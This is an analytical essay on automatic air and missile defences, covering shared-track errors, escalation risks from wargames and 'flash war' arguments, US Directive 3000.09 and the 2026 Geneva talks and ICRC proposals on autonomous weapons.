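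Sharing one track among several batteries makes the network safer on average, but its remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that four batteries each have a 1 percent chance of mistaking a particular friendly aircraft for an enemy. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent, and the chance that all four do is one in 100 million. If all four use one shared track with the same 1 percent error rate, the chance of any mistake falls to 1 percent, but they all make it together, so nobody has a separate picture that might prompt an objection. Pooling the data should also bring the error rate below 1 percent, because one radar may pick up an IFF reply that the others missed.

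Mistakes can enter a shared picture in several ways. Radars that contribute to it need consistent position data and the same north reference. If one is misaligned by half a degree, it places an aircraft 100 kilometres away about 870 metres from its true position. Software that merges only reports within 500 metres of each other would then show two aircraft, one answering IFF and one silent. An interceptor sent after the silent one, which doesn't exist, could find the real jet nearby. An operator can also attach the wrong identity to a correct track, and the error reaches every crew that receives the track. A successful hacker could do the same deliberately. The task force preparing Golden Dome for operations plans to have its first cyber protection and anomaly-detection software in place by the end of 2026.

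A false track does damage even if no interceptor hits a friendly aircraft. If the earlier example had a third threat worth 10 on the screen, and it was a ghost, the best plan for the displayed tracks would be one interceptor for each. The interceptor that should have been the second shot at the larger real missile would go to the ghost instead, raising expected damage from the two real missiles from 2.4 to 4.5. This would happen even though the calculation was correct and every launcher followed it.

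One safeguard is to let software fire only at tracks that two different kinds of sensor confirm. On 2 April 2003, satellites that detect hot exhaust would probably have seen the launch of a real missile. But some real threats, such as low-flying drones, may appear on only one sensor. Those tracks could go to a person for approval, which would be one sensible place for Lozano's trigger points. If 20 threats in a raid of 100 needed approval and each approval took ten seconds, the six operators in the new IBCS van could deal with them in 40 seconds, while Wald's crew of two would need 100 seconds.

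## Whether automatic defences could escalate a crisis

Most of the mistaken shots described so far hit allies or the shooter's own side, and the governments involved held inquiries. In a standoff between rivals, the same mistake could kill the other side's pilots, and that government might respond with missiles. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, which happens when actions make a conflict more severe though no leader intended them to. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises this concern about weapons already in service, because many have fully automated engagement modes.

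### How an automatic weapon could start or widen a war

In 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received a warning from a Soviet early-warning system that the United States had fired five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report it to his superiors, according to Luisa Rodriguez's account for the podcast 80,000 Hours. He correctly judged that the alarm was false. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. An air defence battery that fires at a false target wastes interceptors and may hit something else, as Patriot did in 2003, whereas a system that fires at the supposed launch site attacks a country that has not attacked.

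In a mistaken shootdown, a real object is misidentified, as with the airliner that Vincennes shot down. An error in a shared track could have the same result. The victim's government then usually has hours or days to decide what to do.

Two automatic systems can also react to each other without either malfunctioning, perhaps for several rounds before anyone understands what is happening. Suppose one side's drones jam any radar that locks on to them, and the other side's batteries fire at any source of jamming. A routine drone patrol that strays into radar range will come under fire, although neither side wrote a rule about attacking patrols.

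Pressure to strike first builds before any machine has fired. A government that expects to lose its weapons within minutes of an enemy's decision to attack may feel that it can't wait for proof of an attack. It may strike early, or it may let its own weapons respond without human approval, which makes an exchange of fire between machines more likely.

### RAND's war game

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, explored these dangers in a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players directed China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, in a future East Asia full of autonomous weapons. China left many decisions to AI, including a centralised system called Laoshi, but much of its force still had crews aboard. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people but put more machines at the front.

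The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves. China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

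Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies considered this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus. Some missiles got past the defences, the allies withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

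RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but it is hard to see how speed caused these moves. The Americans misunderstood the blockade, and China may have attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft because nobody would die. The allies then sank the submarine on purpose. The fully autonomous setting used during the exercises was the move most like a ship's automatic defence, and it provoked nothing. This is only mildly reassuring, since no missile or stray aircraft tested those defences until the two sides were already fighting.

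The players also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. This seems a poor signal, because a rival can see a destroyer but not how its weapons are set. The government has to announce the setting, and a false announcement is easy to make. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down. A crew might recognise that an aircraft turning away late is backing off, while a rule based on distance and speed might still classify it as a threat.

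According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting at the front. Losing a machine gives a government less reason to retaliate. The most dangerous combination was machines making the decisions while people were in the line of fire. This classification needs to distinguish machines allowed to shoot down incoming missiles from machines allowed to order a blockade. A destroyer with automatic missile defence and hundreds of sailors aboard appears to belong in the most dangerous category, but China only watched such ships during the exercises and later attacked the fleets in retaliation for the sunken submarine.

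All of this comes from one game, and other players might have ignored the destroyer or opened negotiations. People in such games also have to imagine how an advanced AI would behave, so Laoshi's strange blockade is weak evidence about real software. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, acknowledges the lack of historical data on how such weapons affect crises, but says defence planners have long relied on evidence-based prediction. That is a good reason to run games, but a single game can't show how likely any of its events are.

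### Games since 2020

Later games are better evidence of how people respond to autonomous weapons than of what those weapons would do. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop exercise by the Center for a New American Security and Stanford's Hoover Institution, set six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines in the South China Sea, and the United States and China both had large fleets of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. The participants discussed rules for keeping these craft from colliding or provoking a fight. They concluded that the United States should lead on such rules even if China doesn't agree to them.

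Another Hoover game, described in Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, comes closer to automatic engagement. Participants from government, the armed forces, industry and universities faced a crisis over Taiwan and had to decide how the United States should use a new autonomous weapon. In the script, the president then chose the fully automatic firing mode, and a misfire caused Chinese casualties. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), by the Vox journalist Joshua Keating, describes a Hoover game from autumn 2025 in which he played an adviser to Xi Jinping. The script of that game also included an accident, in which an AI system for defending ships malfunctioned and killed American troops.

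Because the organisers wrote the malfunction into the scenario, these games show what happens after a mistaken shot, but not how often automatic fire would cause one. Games in which AI systems play the leaders, like the one described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), address a third question.

A direct test would need many groups of players facing the same crisis. Half would have defences that fire automatically and half would have defences that wait for approval, but both types would use the same software and have the same realistic error rate. The organisers could then compare how often each kind of group ended up at war.

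### Flash wars and the flash crash

Paul Scharre, who described the settings of Aegis, is the best-known proponent of the idea that automatic systems reacting to each other could start a war. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), he warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the sudden crashes that trading software can cause. He argues that each side automates to avoid being slower than the other, until events move too fast for people to intervene. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared this with share trading, where nobody can intervene within milliseconds.

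Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, made a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagined two hostile swarms operating close together. Neither side could have tested how its software would interact with the other's, because rivals keep their programs secret. At such short range each swarm could quickly destroy much of the other, so each side would have a reason to program its drones to shoot at the first sign of attack. If a sensor then mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, it could set off an exchange of fire between the swarms.

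The analogy refers mainly to 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Market regulators reported that an automated program had been selling $4.1 billion of share-index futures when traders were already nervous. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, trading 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Then an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in that contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

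Scharre argues that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers in financial markets. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause worked because one exchange could impose it on everyone. Nobody can impose a pause on two navies, or undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

But the comparison with trading also exaggerates the speed of a war at sea, and it fits cyberattacks far better than missiles. A trading program can send thousands of orders at almost no cost, but missiles are expensive, limited in number and slow. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes more than five and a half minutes to reach a ship 100 kilometres away. If each side waited to be hit before replying, officers would have time to make telephone calls between rounds. An exchange can run at machine speed only if the systems respond to launches, jamming or radar signals, or if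 the two forces are already very close together, as in Altmann and Sauer's example.

### Whether the replies grow or shrink

Speed alone doesn't make an exchange grow. The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real weapon. Suppose each reply is *r* times as large as the one before. After *n* replies, the size of the latest one, compared with the original incident, is

size = *r*ⁿ

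At one reply every ten seconds, there are 30 replies in five minutes. If each reply is 1.2 times as large as the last, the thirtieth is about 237 times as large as the original incident. If each is 0.9 times as large as the last, the thirtieth is 4 percent as large as the original incident, and the whole exchange never totals more than ten times that incident.

| Each reply compared with the last | Time between replies | Time for 30 replies | Size of the 30th reply |
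|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 237 |
| 1.2 times | 5 minutes | 2½ hours | 237 |
| Equal | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 0.9 times | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.04 |
| 0.9 times | 1 second | 30 seconds | 0.04 |

Slower replies give leaders more time to stop a growing exchange. Instead of five minutes they have two and a half hours, which may well be enough. The speed of replies doesn't change whether the exchange grows, and in the bottom row faster machines only end it sooner.

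A local exchange is also limited by how many missiles the ships carry. If it starts with one missile and each of two ships carries 96, one ship will run short after a little over three minutes at the higher ratio. That is still a disaster for both crews, but the exchange can't keep growing unless other forces join in.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a fictional story that depends on this ratio. Leaders program "red lines" into their drone fleets to look tough, and the fleets respond too strongly to every violation. Each counterattack crosses a more serious red line set by the other side, until almost everyone is dead. This outcome requires each reply to exceed the last and every government to fail to change the rules. A more cautious programmer could specify smaller replies.

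Pure missile defence provokes almost no automatic response, because destroying an incoming missile over the sea gives the attacker's automatic systems no new attack to answer. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation also considers escalation less of a concern with air defences than with offensive weapons, although it warns that air defences could shoot down a civilian aircraft. The flash war argument therefore barely applies to a gun like Phalanx, which fires only at objects heading for the ship. It applies better to weapons that automatically attack whoever fired, or that attack aircraft for coming too close.

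The US Navy's SM-6 interceptor can also attack ships, so a rival's computer might classify a defensive launch as an attack. If that computer is set to fire back automatically, the ratio is no longer close to zero.

Iran's raids on Israel in 2024 fit the idea that interceptors can calm a crisis. The April raid did little damage, and Israel answered within a week with a small strike near Isfahan. Israel struck harder after the October raid, in which more missiles got through. But American pressure and Israel's own plans also affected both decisions, and good defences did not prevent the wars of 2025 and 2026.

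### Circuit breakers that one side can install

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes battlefield versions of the circuit breakers that stock markets introduced after 2010. Software would automatically limit what military AI may do once a conflict's intensity passed a set threshold. For missile defence, the limit would come at the wrong time, because intensity is highest during a saturation attack, when a ship most needs automatic fire. An attacker could also trigger the limit deliberately with cheap decoys.

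The idea works better for weapons that shoot back at the attacker. A navy could let its ships intercept incoming missiles automatically without limit, but require a person's approval for any shot at a ship, a launcher or a crewed aircraft. It could adopt this rule without a referee or a treaty. If one side always replies with 1.2 times what it received and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the size of the exchange by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it slowly shrinks even though one side keeps trying to raise it. This supports the South China Sea exercise's conclusion that rules can be worth having even without China's participation.

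A side that shows restraint by always responding with less force than its opponent may lose more ships. In RAND's wargame, the allies' caution left them reacting to China's moves, and they were the ones who withdrew.

### Pressure to strike first

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz focuses mainly on leaders' expectations. If leaders believe a faster opponent could defeat them before they had time to respond, they have a reason to attack early or give their own machines more authority. He also sees a restraint, since commanders dislike weapons they can't control. Rivals can count each other's missiles but can't measure the quality of each other's software, so either side may overestimate how fast the other is.

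CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that people will remain central at the start of a crisis. It argues that the danger is greater once fighting has begun, when neither side knows how the other's algorithms will behave.

Interceptors may not relieve this pressure. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and one of them also has 40 interceptors that never miss. If the defended country attacks first and destroys 70 of its rival's missiles on the ground, its interceptors can stop the remaining 30. If it waits and the rival fires all 100, 60 get through. The defence is far more valuable to a country that attacks first, and a rival that knows this has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. Automatic fire adds to the problem only if people would be too slow to use all 40 interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly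 for reasons like these.

Defences can also make escalation less likely, because a country that expects most of its forces to survive a first strike doesn't need to act on an uncertain warning. Interceptors around missile bases and command posts are more likely to have this effect than interceptors around cities, because they protect the country's ability to retaliate but do less to shield it from retaliation for its own attack.

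### When the loss is only a machine

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran wargames in which national security professionals faced a crisis after their side lost an aircraft. Some groups lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. Those who lost a drone responded less forcefully, and a survey experiment supported this finding. Because he compared groups that differed in one respect, his games are better evidence on their narrow question than RAND's single game is on its broad one.

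His result fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off air strikes on Iran, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that if an automatic battery destroys a rival's drone by mistake, the rival's leaders will probably have time to think and less reason for revenge. They don't show what two automatic systems would do to each other, because the restraint came from people who knew that nobody had died. Software would respond with the same restraint only if its programmers specified which targets had crews.

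People may also be more willing to take risks when only machines are likely to be lost. In RAND's game, China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft, and the allies eventually responded by killing a submarine's crew. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely, partly by improving a country's chances of success and lowering the economic cost of fighting. This danger differs from inadvertent escalation because the leaders in the model choose to fight.

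Defenders can find it hard to tell drones from crewed aircraft, because a large surveillance drone and a crewed patrol aircraft can fly at similar speeds and heights. A battery set to shoot down only drones could therefore still kill a rival's crew, and players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames responded most forcefully to that kind of loss.

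## What the US directive and the Geneva talks allow

Whether a battery may fire automatically at a target that could have a crew depends on whose rules it operates under. In the United States the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. Both versions list saturation attacks as a reason to let a weapon select its own targets. Governments have also discussed international limits in Geneva for 13 years. In autumn 2026 they agreed on a definition but not a treaty.

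### The exemption for saturation attacks

The first edition of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) created a special review for autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops received it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, were exempt from this review. So were "human-supervised" autonomous weapons intended for local defence of crewed bases and platforms (such as ships) against "time-critical or saturation attacks", a description that fits Phalanx.

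The directive covers attacks that are either time-critical or saturating, which are the two pressures in the earlier time budget. A single Sunburn missile at the horizon is time-critical but doesn't saturate a ship's defenses, while a hundred slow drones may saturate them even if the ship has several minutes to respond. Neither edition of the directive explains how fast or how large an attack must be to qualify.

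The exemption did not cover weapons that select humans as targets on their own, but an armed service could still ask the three officials to approve one. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

The exemption also does little to control what happens during a raid. It depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so it mostly determines who must approve the weapon before development and fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exempt categories, but the rules of engagement and the ship's or battery's own orders determine which mode the crew uses in a raid. If the directive had existed in 2003, Patriot's automatic mode would apparently have qualified for the exemption, since the batteries were guarding crewed bases against ballistic missiles, and the F/A-18 that one of them shot down would have been no safer.

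### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". It required targets to be "materiel", where the earlier wording had excluded human targets. It extended the exemption in two ways.

The first change adds "networked defense" to the 2012 wording, which covered onboard defence of a platform and static defence of an installation. The addition includes cases where the weapon is not at the base it protects. A launcher on the IBCS network could therefore use another unit's radar and fire automatically to protect a base some distance away, without a senior review. The defence must still be local, and it must protect an installation or platform with people in it. Golden Dome is supposed to protect a whole country, so an interceptor in orbit that fired by itself would probably need the review.

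The second extension is a new category for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Its wording omits "local" and any reference to time-critical or saturation attacks. An uncrewed boat can therefore carry a gun that fires by itself at an approaching object, even if the attack is small and slow, as long as an operator supervises and the target is materiel. A practical reason for this is that nobody is aboard to defend the boat.

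Oddly, the conditions are looser when no lives are at stake on the defender's side. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "materiel", and older editions listed ships, tanks and aircraft as examples. On that reading, a crewed patrol aircraft is a materiel target, and a weapon could kill its crew to save an uncrewed boat. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that this would be a poor choice in a crisis. The directive's exemption doesn't forbid it, though rules of engagement could.

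The 2023 edition also dropped a sentence from the 2012 edition that required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to choose new targets if communications failed. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still covers much of what that sentence required. A drone designed to pick new targets when jammed would count as autonomous, and would need the senior review if the military wanted it for attack.

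Another change requires the controls to show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready on 2 April 2003, expecting to decide about firing later, needed this information.

### How late a supervisor may be

An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon can meet this requirement even if the operator may be too late to stop the first shot. The amount of harm depends on the weapon's rate of fire as well as the operator's speed. If an operator took ten seconds to recognise a false track, an Iron Dome launcher could already have fired all its interceptors.

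Testers could apply the definition strictly by feeding false targets to trained crews, timing how long they take to intervene, and working out what the weapon would have hit by then. The directive calls for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, but sets no figure for the delay or the damage. It also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never firing. That is reasonable for a weapon meant to stop missiles, but it leaves open whether Patriot's 2003 record of two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties would be acceptable.

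Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review, and the services must certify that operators have been trained. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for non-exempt weapons. The 2012 edition did not allow this waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of all autonomous weapons the services acquire.

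### Judgment without a human in the loop

Michael Horowitz, whose work on automation bias appears earlier, ran the Pentagon's emerging-capabilities policy office when the 2023 edition of the directive came out. He has pointed out that the directive has never required a human in the loop, though officials and journalists often assume it does. The text supports him. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A requirement to approve every target would contradict the exemption for saturation attacks.

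An officer can therefore exercise judgment before the attack, for example by loading an Aegis rule for low, fast contacts that do not answer IFF, even if the computer then picks every target. The directive distinguishes this from approving a cluster of tracks already on the screen. A "specific target group" has to be a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general class of target. In the earlier illustration, the officer who approves eight approaching missiles together is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while the officer who authorises fire at anything resembling them is using an autonomous one.

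Groups of targets don't always stay together, however. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them individually. A missile defence has a milder version of this problem. If a ninth track joins the eight after the officer has approved them, the software must either leave it out or add it to the group, in which case the software has selected a target.

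The weak point of the standard is the word "appropriate", which has no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. Their reasoning is reasonable, since any fixed rule strict enough for an attack drone in a city would make Phalanx useless against a supersonic missile. But without a definition, outsiders can hardly ever show that a commander used too little judgment.

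### The revision that the White House ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported it as an order to speed up adoption. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending.

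No revised text had appeared by the end of November, so the 2023 wording remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because it can finish a policy without announcing it. Nobody outside the government can say whether a new edition would widen, narrow or keep the saturation exemption.

The Pentagon did quietly revise another document in April, its doctrine on joint targeting, which is the official procedure for choosing what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It also says that the speed of future warfare and progress by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This extends the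 argument from speed, which is strongest for a ship under missile attack, to the choice of targets in general. The doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of the AI tools the official had in mind, but it is wrong as a description of American weapons in general, since Phalanx has been able to select and fire at targets without approval for more than four decades.

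### Congress, purchasing rules and Anthropic

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of this into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specify what it requires. Weapons would have to allow for supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, have fail-safes that return control to a person, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also write the existing review process into law and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

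Most of this changes little for defences against saturation attacks, because the exempt weapons already need a supervisor who can stop them. Attack drones that lose their link would have more trouble meeting the requirements. The provisions on record-keeping are the most useful for air defence. The committee wants a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would include incidents like Patriot's false tracks and the IFF faults on Gettysburg, so investigators could compare them before someone died. Logs of target selection would also show which mode a battery was in, which nearly every public account of the recent raids leaves out.

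The same Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. DOT&E, the office that would check the weapons, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. Liang thinks it is uncertain whether the Senate language will get through Congress.

Defense Secretary Hegseth issued new guidance on counter-drone weapons in autumn 2026, followed by a corrected copy. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes it as an attempt to reform slow approvals for buying and fielding such weapons. Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the guidance changes who may fire or when, but it could still have an indirect effect. A counter-drone gun that falls under the saturation exemption skips the senior review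 and goes through the ordinary purchasing approvals that Hegseth wants to speed up. If the services save time by testing less, crews will get weapons that may make mistakes testing would have caught.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, concerned language models. In January Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive measures against the company. Phalanx and Aegis can fire automatically without a language model, so the outcome hardly affects them. But the dispute shows how loosely people use the term "fully autonomous". The directive doesn't define it, and its definition of an autonomous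 weapon already covers Phalanx.

### The text of September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, an expert group open to all member states adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the adoption a positive signal at a time of growing polarisation.

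The text is not a treaty or a draft treaty. During the last week the chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph because of one verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, and he thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition, records the exchange. Switzerland and Austria told him that the remaining text was the minimum they could accept.

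Lundgren and Wood quote the agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by the person operating it. In another United Nations transcript, the chairman explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but had not adopted them.

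This brings many missile defences inside the definition. Lundgren and Wood object that it is far too broad, because a system built only to hit objects can still kill people when debris falls on a town. A government could keep such a system outside the definition by arguing that debris is not part of the engagement, but the chairman's emphasis on capability and effects makes that argument harder. A Patriot battery stays inside the definition even when its crew approves every shot, because it is still capable of firing by itself. The American directive similarly treats a new weapon with both crew-approved and automatic modes as autonomous for the purpose of deciding whether it needs review.

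The chairman's account of target groups also resembles the American one. A formation that the attack's planners have identified themselves counts as a specific group, and a weapon limited to such groups falls outside the definition. A weapon meets the definition if people name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects belong to it.

The text prohibits some weapons that meet the definition and regulates the others, a structure that Bonnie Docherty praised in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The July draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For the rest, it required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and adequately predictable and reliable target selection.

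Governments disagree about how much control the text requires. Hours before the group adopted it, Turkey's delegate said that its references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase. She added that Turkey read the text as permitting autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Such advance authorisation would cover a warship with a loaded doctrine. Turkey's reading does not bind other governments, but the text would probably not have won consensus if it had clearly ruled out such defences.

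### Two more years to develop an instrument

Campaigners wanted the CCW's review conference in November to begin treaty negotiations. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) proposed a one-year mandate for a binding protocol. By the conference, more than 100 states favoured a treaty, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

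The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol. The conference president told Swiss radio and television that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

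Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the group is tasked with producing an instrument for the first time, but every member state can still prevent it from becoming law. The UN General Assembly doesn't require consensus, and in October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty made there could go ahead despite some governments' objections, but it would not bind those governments.

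The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules, and the Guardian reported that Russia dragged out the talks. Israel's position is less well documented. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* cites Lex International, which lists Israel with the United States, Russia and India among the main opponents of negotiations. None of them blocked the September text, so they oppose a treaty but have not refused to discuss limits.

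### Missiles, aircraft and people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most specific proposals about targets. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that use a target profile representing a person. It would limit all other autonomous weapons to engaging "military objectives by nature", and gives missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples. An earlier draft in Geneva contained this second restriction, but the July draft left it out.

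The table compares how these rules would apply to three versions of an automatic, supervised defence of a crewed ship or base. The entries for aircraft are interpretations, because none of the texts covers that case directly.

| Rules | Fires only at missiles | Also fires at crewed military aircraft | Also fires at people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | No senior review | Unclear | Senior review |
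| US directive, 2023 | No senior review, even if networked | Probably no senior review | Senior review |
| Geneva draft, July 2026 | Allowed with human judgement and control | Allowed on the same terms | No specific ban |
| ICRC proposals | Allowed with limits | Probably allowed with limits | Banned |

The US directive and the proposals in the Geneva talks all allow a defence that fires only at missiles. The ICRC accepts such a defence because a missile is very unlikely to be a civilian object when the weapon strikes it, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

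Small drones are harder to classify. A Shahed is a weapon by nature, but a commercial quadcopter becomes a military objective only when someone uses it to drop grenades or direct artillery. On a strict reading of the ICRC's proposal, a turret could fire automatically at the Shahed but would need a person to approve a shot at the quadcopter. If the quadcopter flies at 50 metres per second, the person has enough time to do this when it is detected 8 kilometres away, but only six seconds when it appears from behind a building 300 metres away.

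Crewed aircraft expose a gap in all these rules. The ICRC accepts tanks and warships as targets even though people are inside them, so its ban covers weapons whose sensors look for people, not every weapon that might kill them. The American term "materiel" appears to work the same way. Such a rule permits automatic fire at a hostile bomber, but it depends on the system identifying the bomber correctly. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen over Kuwait in 2003 was defending itself against what its computer had classified as a missile, a lawful target under every row of the table.

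The Geneva rules would have helped little there anyway. The laws of war mainly protect civilians and fighters who are wounded or have surrendered, so most of their safeguards don't cover a friendly jet on its way home. Airliners have more protection under these laws, and a battery whose target profile also matched them would conflict with the requirement for predictable effects. The American directive is more relevant to protecting friendly military aircraft, because it requires testing to reduce "unintended engagements", a term that covers any person or object the commander didn't mean to attack.

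The parties disagree most clearly about automatic fire at people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could fire at people without a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. The Pentagon would send a proposal for such a weapon to three senior officials, who could approve it. A commander whose base is attacked by drones and infantry together might be tempted to use the same turret against both, but the saturation exemption would cover only the drones.

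Missile defence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason some governments resist a treaty. Israel depends on missile defence more than most countries, yet even the ICRC's proposals would leave automatic interception of rockets and missiles legal. Ukraine faces hundreds of drones on many nights and has guns that may already fire without approval. Still, according to LB.ua, it was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.
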